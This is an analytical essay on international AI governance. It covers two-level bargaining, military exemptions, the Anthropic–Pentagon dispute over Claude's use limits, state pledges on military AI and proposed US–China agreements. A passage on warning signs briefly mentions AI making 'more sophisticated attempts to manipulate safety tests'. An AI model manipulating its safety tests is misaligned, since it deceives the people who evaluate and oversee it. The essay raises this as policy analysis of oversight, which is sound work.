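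Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments, but each must also get the deal past people at home who can stop it, such as legislators or ministries. The deals that would pass at home make up a negotiator's win-set, and an agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

### How a veto at home changes the deal

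In the earlier bargaining example, a leader and a follower divided 100, and would have got 45 and 25 without a deal. The table shows what happens to Nash's split of 60 and 40 if either side's defence ministry can block a deal that gives its country too little.

| Least the leader's ministry accepts | Least the follower's ministry accepts | Possible shares for the leader | Leader gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
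| No veto | No veto | 45 to 75 | 60 |
| 65 | No veto | 65 to 75 | 65 |
| No veto | 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 |
| 65 | 45 | None | 45, with no deal |

A veto on one side narrows the range of possible deals but improves that side's terms. If the leader's ministry would block a split that gives the follower 40, the follower can't hold out for it and would still rather have 35 than 25. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator with little freedom at home can use that constraint to win concessions abroad. But if both ministries have a veto, there may be no possible deal, even though both governments would have accepted a 60–40 split.

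The follower also has to believe the veto is real. If it refuses to concede more than 60, it gets 25 when the veto is real and 40 when the leader is bluffing. Conceding 65 guarantees it 35, which is better if it thinks the veto has more than a one in three chance of being real. Leaders therefore have a reason to exaggerate how stubborn their generals are.

A government can sometimes buy its own ministry's support for a deal. Suppose the leader's ministry insists on 78, which rules out any deal, but would accept 70 in return for 5 in extra spending. The government would be left with 65, 20 more than it would get without a deal. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control, describes how American presidents with dovish reputations can get around opposition at home by striking similar bargains with other elites. To win Senate votes for New START in 2010, President Obama promised to spend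 about $85 billion over ten years on the nuclear weapons complex.

The concessions that win a military's support can undo part of the agreement. In 1963 the American military chiefs supported a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a defence ministry accepted a slowdown in return for more chips of its own.

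Divisions within a government can also help it reach an agreement. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Putnam argues this was possible only because a faction in each government already wanted the policy that other governments were demanding. An official who thinks the military is adopting AI too fast could use a rival state's demand for limits to win the argument at home.

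A leader may also sign in good faith and then fail to deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in 1979, but the Senate never ratified it. A military that acts without telling its leader is harder for a rival to judge. President Biden said that Xi Jinping hadn't known where the Chinese balloon was when the United States shot it down in 2023. If so, Biden could not have inferred Xi's intentions from the balloon's movements.

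### The military exemption

Negotiators can most easily avoid a defence ministry's veto by exempting the ministry from the agreement. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military and national security systems, whoever operates them, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The Act does cover a military system later used for civilian policing. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention also excludes national defence.

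These exemptions do limited harm in a law that protects citizens from faulty products, but in an agreement between rivals to hold back, they give a cheater a place to hide. Suppose inspectors had a 50% chance of discovering a secret training project in time at a civilian data centre, but only a 5% chance at a military one. A state that wanted to cheat would use the military site, so the chance of catching it in time would be 5%, far below the 32% needed in Gan's example.

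Suspicion alone could break the agreement, even if the rival has done nothing wrong. In the earlier stag hunt with risks of 50% and 60%, a state held back only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would too. Suppose it is 90% sure that the rival's companies will comply, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the restricted work has moved to a military laboratory. Its confidence that the rival is holding back is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, which is below two-thirds, so it races.

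Nuclear inspections have a similar gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries without nuclear weapons run submarines on nuclear fuel. Under the standard inspection agreement, a state can remove that fuel from inspection while it is in military use. The state must tell inspectors how much material it is removing, and inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. No state had used this exemption by 2021, when Australia announced plans for nuclear-powered submarines.

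An AI agreement could copy that condition. Each country could keep a declared number of chips for its armed forces, and inspectors would count those chips but not otherwise examine them. If the number were small enough, even a secret project that used all the chips would be slow. The defence ministry could keep its work secret, while the rival would know the limit on how much secret work the chips allowed.

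### One model for civilian and military work

A declared limit on military chips works only if civilian chips aren't used for military purposes. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have managed to limit rockets, aircraft and warships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether states can control a technology depends on how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the economy.

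If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more intrusive access to find a violation. If the technology is also widely embedded, that access exposes far more than the weapons in question. This trade-off made Iraq refuse inspectors. Cooperation is hardest when both problems occur together. Battleships had neither problem, but a frontier model can summarise medical records in one data centre and choose targets in another, using chips that look the same.

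A limit on development avoids some of this difficulty because it does not have to distinguish between uses. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1974, when they agreed to cap underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons. Both also had programmes for using nuclear explosions in mining and construction, and an explosion for digging a canal could have served as a weapons test. So in 1976 they signed a second treaty that set the same cap for peaceful explosions. A cap on training runs could also apply whatever the model was for.

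The defence ministry would then have to accept the cap for its own models. It could more easily accept a promise to restrict only certain uses, such as autonomous weapons, but inspectors would have to know what the model was doing. Even the company that makes the model may not know that, as a dispute in early 2026 showed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

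In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that no supplier should be able to veto military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends that view, arguing that a company's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. Another argument for the Pentagon's view is that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight.

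On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to switch. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under a law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The next morning his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that they were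 "very close".

The dispute has produced two conflicting rulings under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Lin, however, had found that Anthropic had no way to shut Claude down once the military had it.

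On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

### Whether a customer can break a common line

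Hours after the talks with Anthropic failed, OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists limits much like Anthropic's and calls them "generally shared by several other frontier labs". So the suppliers had something like a common position, but they had not promised one another to stick to it.

A large customer can break suppliers' shared insistence on a limit by moving its business. Suppose the Pentagon will spend 12, and three suppliers each value a limit on military uses at 3. If all three insist on the limit, the Pentagon accepts it and buys equally from each, so each gets 4 in sales plus the 3 it values the limit at, for a total of 7. A supplier that drops the limit while the others insist gets the whole 12. Once one has dropped it, a second supplier can do the same and get 6, or refuse and get nothing. Blacklisting makes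 refusal even worse. If there were only one capable supplier, the Pentagon would have to accept the limit or do without.

By May the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives to Anthropic. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and OpenAI among them, and quotes Michael as saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reports that the arrangement with suppliers allowed "any lawful use", the wording Anthropic had refused. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

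OpenAI denies that it gave way. It says its contract has more safeguards than Anthropic's had, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* calls the conditions the Pentagon accepted "functionally identical" to Anthropic's. But the published wording is weaker than Anthropic's conditions. It allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes, and bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, although OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed. After the announcement, OpenAI obtained an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance.

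OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon makes violations easier to detect than Anthropic's did. The model runs only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI employees with security clearance work alongside the military, so they have at least some chance of noticing a forbidden use. Anthropic had stricter terms but would not have known if the Pentagon had broken them.

The Pentagon got frontier AI on the terms it wanted without making Anthropic give in. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It had told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but Lin suspended them in March, and the company still raised a record sum on the stock market in November.

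A formal pact among suppliers might have held out longer, but it could have been illegal. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. AI companies could argue that they were refusing for safety rather than money, but the court rejected a safety argument from engineers in 1978.

The dispute gives foreign governments a reason to discount any company's promise about military use, because the company's own government can buy elsewhere or punish it. A law would be more reliable. If Congress banned a use, contracts that allow any lawful use would no longer permit it. The ban would apply to every supplier at once, so none would lose business by refusing.

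### What states have promised about military AI

States have made several promises of their own about military AI. None is legally binding, and the broadest ask for little.

| Promise | Who joined | Who stayed out | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US political declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia | Published policies |
| REAIM summit in Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the US | China, Russia | Published policies |
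| REAIM summit in A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | US, China, Russia | Published policies |
| Statement on nuclear use, 2024 | US, China | Russia | Nothing |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, 2026 | All 128 parties to a UN weapons convention | None of the parties | Nothing yet |

Under the American declaration, states should use military AI in line with international law, train its operators, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. A February 2023 draft also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. Outsiders can tell whether a state has adopted a policy on these points, but not whether its forces follow it.

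The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in February 2023, when the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. The Netherlands had not invited Russia. China declined to endorse the more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, and in February 2026 the United States also stayed out. The 2026 text set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, risk assessments and clear chains of command. Its signatories included Canada, Germany, France, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

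In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022. The Lima agreement matters because China and the United States made it directly with each other, but it probably changed little, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to AI. It still allows AI to detect an apparent attack and recommend a response to a president with minutes to decide. Neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system to check whether AI is used this way.

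The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any of the 128 parties can veto a text. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a text would have only a 28% chance of passing. Halfway through the November 2026 conference in Geneva, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding treaty within a year.

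UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended without a commitment to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, says an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft it, and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The consensus rule kept the major military powers in the talks, but it also lets any of them block the result.

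Supporters could negotiate elsewhere and let the objectors stay out. The landmine treaty was made this way in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only weak rules. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and five members later left, partly because Russia had stayed out.

A binding treaty would also need a way to check whether a human approved each attack. The same drone can wait for permission or attack by itself, depending on its software, so photographs and hardware inspections would be little help. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed record of each attack and hand over only a digital fingerprint of it. If somebody later questioned an attack, the state would open the record, and inspectors could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. The state would still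 have to agree to open the record, and a record that an officer pressed a button wouldn't show whether the officer had time to consider the attack.

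## Assessing the proposed US–China agreements

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has promised the other that it will slow AI development. Three proposals would go further. Some strategists think the two countries could restrain each other through threats, without a signed agreement.

### The four proposals

Amodei proposes a series of increasingly ambitious agreements with China, starting with bans on plainly dangerous uses of AI, then testing before release, and finally a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones only as far as they can deal with the difficulty of verifying compliance. The proposal does not include a pause, which Amodei called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, partly because a pause might let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first.

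The speed limit could be a waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait slows self-improvement by a larger proportion when development is faster. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each model and can't start on the next one during a 75-day wait. Each cycle then takes 195 days, about 1.6 times as long as without the wait. If AI cut the development time to 30 days, the cycle would take 105 days, 3.5 times as long as without the wait.

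Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is much more ambitious. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart it in 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work. The two governments would control sales of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both countries can audit. Until the pause, companies could keep developing and selling AI under a capability limit that rises at the same rate in both countries.

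The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe AI.

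MIRI's plan also covers countries that stay outside the agreement. Members would share computing power for beneficial uses, while outsiders would lose access to advanced chips and could not sell AI services to members. Any country that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes this sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on chips and power supplies.

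### How they do on the checks

The table shows how each proposal fares on the five checks, whether it covers companies and militaries, and whether anyone would carry out the punishment for cheating.

| | Amodei's ladder | Plan A | MIRI's halt | Threatened sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do both countries gain? | Probably, since neither wants a catastrophic accident, but a speed limit costs more than the lower rungs. | China gains a tie, while the United States gains only if it fears catastrophe enough to give up its lead. | Only if both think superintelligence is extremely dangerous, because the halt could last decades. | Both gain if the threat prevents a race, but both could lose badly if one carries it out. |
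| Would third countries join? | Bans on dangerous uses need them, because anyone can download an open-weight model. | Probably, since they would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. | Many would, because they would otherwise lose access to chips. | They don't have to join, but few could make a similar threat themselves. |
| Are the terms acceptable to the follower? | The lower rungs are, but a speed limit alongside export controls could look like a way to keep China behind. | Yes, because both countries would work under the same limit. | Perhaps, because a halt would keep China behind but also stop the United States from winning. | Yes, because the follower can hold back the leader without slowing down itself. |
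| Would the others catch cheating in time? | They could test released models, but would struggle to see how a company uses its models internally. | They would probably catch a large project, but smaller ones become more dangerous as algorithms improve. | They would probably catch large training runs, and could inspect suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. | They would depend mainly on spies, since inspectors would have no right of access. |
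| Does it survive a shift in power? | The lower rungs might, but a country that expected to win soon could drop the speed limit. | This is doubtful, because the two governments would keep having to renegotiate the limit. | A state that leaves must first give up its chips, but nobody could make a great power do so. | The threat weakens if data centres become harder to find or destroy. |
| Does it cover companies and militaries? | National laws could bind companies, but military laboratories would be hard to check. | It covers companies, but militaries would have to let a rival audit their data centres. | It covers both on paper, and also forbids researchers to help banned projects abroad. | It covers any project that a rival can find, including military ones. |
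| Would anyone carry out the punishment? | Probably, because each country could respond by dropping its own limit. | Each country could destroy the other's chips, but would lose its own. | The coalition could punish a small country, but would risk war with a nuclear power. | A cyberattack is believable, but a missile strike on a nuclear power is much less so. |

The gain from an agreement depends partly on how long the restraint lasts. In a simulation from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a full race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk falls to 27%, but if only the leader pauses, it still falls to 29%. The leader can't safely pause for longer alone, because the follower would overtake it. With an agreement, both could pause for 24 months, which lowers the risk to 7%.

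Those figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the other country's project continues and can still cause a catastrophe, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, hardly lower than in a race. The two countries would therefore need to agree on safety work as well as on speed.

A halt of unknown length is harder to justify than a temporary pause, because it also postpones the benefits. In the earlier example of two evenly matched states, mutual restraint was worth 57 to each, and neither wanted to race alone if the risk of catastrophe from doing so exceeded 43%. If a very long halt reduced the value of restraint to 40, that threshold would rise to 60%. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a scenario in which one of the two countries has become fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has serious doubts about building it. Neither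 government is close to that view today.

MIRI expects its coalition to be hardest to join at the beginning, because a few members would have to monitor everyone else. Suppose 24 countries matter and each outsider costs the same to monitor. Four members would each have to pay for monitoring five outsiders, while 12 members would each pay for monitoring only one. MIRI therefore wants the large economies to join first and pay most of the cost. The threat to withhold chips would then be strong, since the coalition would include nearly all the countries that can make them. An outsider could still hire researchers from member countries and develop algorithms that need fewer chips.

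Plan A should appeal to China because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a country that is losing the race gains from an enforced tie. But the plan assumes that American leaders will be wise enough to accept a tie. The earlier bargaining examples suggest that a country that is ahead would want a side payment, while the plan's main benefits go to everyone.

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or about 5%, to stay unaccounted for. Under Gan's square-root rule, a country that hid 5% of its research chips could do secret research at 22% of full speed, compared with 12% if it hid 1.5%. The hidden project would therefore need about half as long as the AI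 Futures Project estimates, leaving aside any growth in computing power.

Equal limits also make a pause harder to maintain. Gan finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months to gain a decisive advantage. It would fail if three months were enough. Even with a six-month gap between the countries, cooperation in Gan's main example lasts less than 19 months, while Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

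Plan A is vague about how the two governments would change the rules. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses one of the plan's examples, in which a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. Chinese regulators approve it, but American regulators want a ban, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a deal. The critique argues that governments sign treaties to avoid settling disputes this way. A reply from the plan's side, posted under the critique, says that openness about research would still be a significant improvement on the status quo.

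MIRI's draft is more precise. It would let a technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, unless the coalition's council objected. The coalition could then react to a breakthrough before its members' governments had finished debating, but the United States and China would still need to agree on who sits on the technical body.

None of the proposals deals fully with armed forces. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that regulating AI in mobile devices such as weapons faces severe political obstacles, even where verification of other AI activities looks workable. China might also struggle to enforce a treaty on its own companies. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a description of China's current AI enforcement as "selective and uneven", and argues that Chinese regulators may lack the independence or power to apply an international treaty consistently.

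### Whether anyone would carry out the punishment

A threat deters cheating only if the potential cheater expects the other side to carry it out, but carrying it out may hurt both sides. In the first prisoner's dilemma, each company scored 3 when both paced and 1 when both raced, and each threatened to race for good if the other cheated. Once one of them has cheated, both would rather return to 3 than stay at 1. If the injured company agrees to go back to pacing without punishing the breach, the cheater gets 4 once and 3 in every later round, so it scores more overall than if it had never cheated.

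Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never both prefer to drop the punishment for a violation and start again. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin published one of the standard definitions in 1989. An agreement can meet this definition if the injured party benefits from the punishment.

Suppose that after a breach, the cheater has to pace for one round while the injured company races, and then both go back to pacing. The cheater scores 0 in that round and the injured company scores 4, so the injured company has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheater accepts it if it values the next round at least one third as much as the present one, because refusing would earn it only 1 now and delay the return to 3. Valuing the next round that much also makes cheating unattractive. The short punishment therefore deters cheating just as effectively as a threat to race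 forever, and it is much more believable.

The limited response suggested earlier, in which the injured country matches the cheater's extra training, would work this way if the cheater stopped in the meantime. But the cheater would have to accept inspections while its rival caught up or moved ahead. A country that thought it was close to a decisive lead would refuse, because it would no longer need its rival's cooperation.

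#### Resuming the race

In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating in time gets a payoff of 1 if it resumes the race and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to resume is credible. These payoffs are based on a 40% chance that a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe. If that chance were above 53% and nothing else changed, the country would do better to wait, and its threat would no longer be credible.

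Gan's model also rules out forgiveness, because a country that has started to advance can't stop. In reality it could, and both countries would prefer to resume the pause, which is worth 2.5 to each. Suppose a potential cheater expects that, if caught, it will get 2 from a settlement instead of 1 from a race. Deterring it would then require a 58% chance of catching it in time, instead of 32%. At the start of the pause, that much monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 1.97, more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. If the cheater expected complete forgiveness, only certain discovery would deter it.

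#### Cutting trade

A government can restrict trade quickly and restore it later, but its own companies lose sales too. Beijing has reason to doubt that Washington would restrict trade for long over a disputed violation, because Washington backed down from its restrictions over the Soviet pipeline and, more recently, on chips.

A smaller penalty could deter cheating better than a larger one if the injured country is more likely to impose it. Suppose a country gains 10 by cheating, and the other side is certain to discover it. If the penalty is 30 but the other side has only a 20% chance of imposing it, the expected penalty is 6, which is too little. If the penalty is 12 and the chance is 90%, the expected penalty is 10.8, which is enough. The injured country would have more reason to impose a penalty if it also gained from it. Each country could, for instance, deposit money with a neutral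 state, which would pay it to the other after a proven breach. Neither would then have much reason to forgive a breach, though the neutral state would need to withstand pressure from whichever country lost its deposit.

#### Sabotage

The risk of war makes sabotage a doubtful threat. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe is 30% if one country races and 40% if both do. A country whose rival is racing can join the race and get 36. It could instead sabotage the rival's project, which would either return both to mutual restraint, worth 57, or start a war, worth −100. Sabotage is the better choice only if the chance of war is below about 13%, or below 2% if war is worth −1,000.

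A country that has fallen too far behind to race has less to lose. It would get only 14 by doing nothing, so it would accept up to a 27% chance of the less terrible war. The threat of sabotage is therefore both most believable and most likely to lead to war when it comes from a country that is losing badly.

MIRI cites Iran, whose nuclear programme other countries have repeatedly sabotaged, as a precedent for dealing with a state that breaks the rules. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. MIRI's other precedent, North Korea, built nuclear weapons and has kept them despite heavy sanctions. Both cases are better evidence about how a coalition might treat a small country than about how the United States and China might treat each other.

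Deterrence also needs a clear signal that someone has crossed the line. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a rival was close to superintelligence. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this problem with the part of Plan A that lets each country destroy the other's chips. It adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI could gain by destroying both sides' chips. China might also worry, it says, about an unstable American president destroying the chips by mistake or on impulse.

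MIRI rejects deterrence for another reason. It expects some powerful governments or companies to be so sure of winning that no threat would stop them. A coalition would therefore have to make superintelligence impossible to build. MIRI compares this coalition to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, which shows that rivals can cooperate and make great sacrifices against a danger they both recognise. But a hostile army is much easier to recognise than a dangerous AI system, and MIRI accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does.

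### The case against any deal

China may not want an agreement. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century make Chinese officials wary of a deal that could keep their country in second place. American diplomats complain that China uses talks for political gain. In 2022, for example, it ended talks on climate change because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan.

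China may also expect to catch up without a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. Supporters of Plan A reply that a smaller lead would give the United States more reason to want a deal, since the country falling behind usually wants one more. But both countries have to want a deal at the same time, which is most likely when neither can tell who would win.

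Better monitoring would not create that common interest. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an agreement, but can't give it a reason to keep the agreement once technology, leaders or the balance of power have changed. Friedman also disputes that Plan A would work without trust, because each country would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the rules of evidence.

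Some people think an agreement would be undesirable even if it held. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and are limited by a shortage of computing power. If so, a deal that relaxed the chip controls could help an authoritarian government catch up. Opponents of Plan A also fear surveillance, because governments could inspect most of what people do with AI. Worldwide, the plan would allow the equivalent of only 100,000 H100 chips for consumer services guaranteed to keep no record of what users ask, but up to 100 billion for those without that guarantee. The plan's supporters reply that it would still work with much more private use.

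These objections are strongest against Plan A and MIRI's halt, which would require both countries to open their data centres and give up a possible victory. They apply less to a promise that involves little sacrifice and exposes few secrets.

### The case for a limited deal

The two governments disagree about privacy, censorship and military power, but neither wants to lose control of AI. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that they should therefore agree on when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests warning signs that include AI doing much more of the research on AI without human help, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and sudden progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities. When a sign appeared, companies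 would slow or pause certain kinds of development before AI reached a dangerous level.

The leading country would usually see the warning signs first. If only the country with the dangerous model had to pause, an eight-month pause would erase an eight-month American lead. If both countries had to pause, China would have to stop because of a danger in American models and would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted. This is the same problem as the earlier dispute about freezing China in second place, but it would last a few months instead of many years, so each side would lose less by conceding.

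Punishments for breaking a limited agreement are also more believable. If China stopped testing its models before release, the United States could stop sharing its testing methods without starting a race or a war. Supporters also doubt that China is as determined to race as many Americans assume. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the claim that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts, though a limited deal would be a safer way to test these doubts than a unilateral American pause.

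The two governments have some practical places to start. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. Preparing would be useful even if the governments decided not to slow AI development, because they might change their minds after an accident and have little time to develop inspections. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests an official dialogue on other military uses of AI, building on the 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons.

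Experts were cautious about even this much in September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published on 14 September, less than two weeks before the two leaders met in Washington, also advised readers not to rule them out. The experts in Asia whom Lim and Kok interviewed later that month were divided even about an incident channel. The governments have since announced that channel, but they have not agreed on a warning sign that would make either of them slow AI development.
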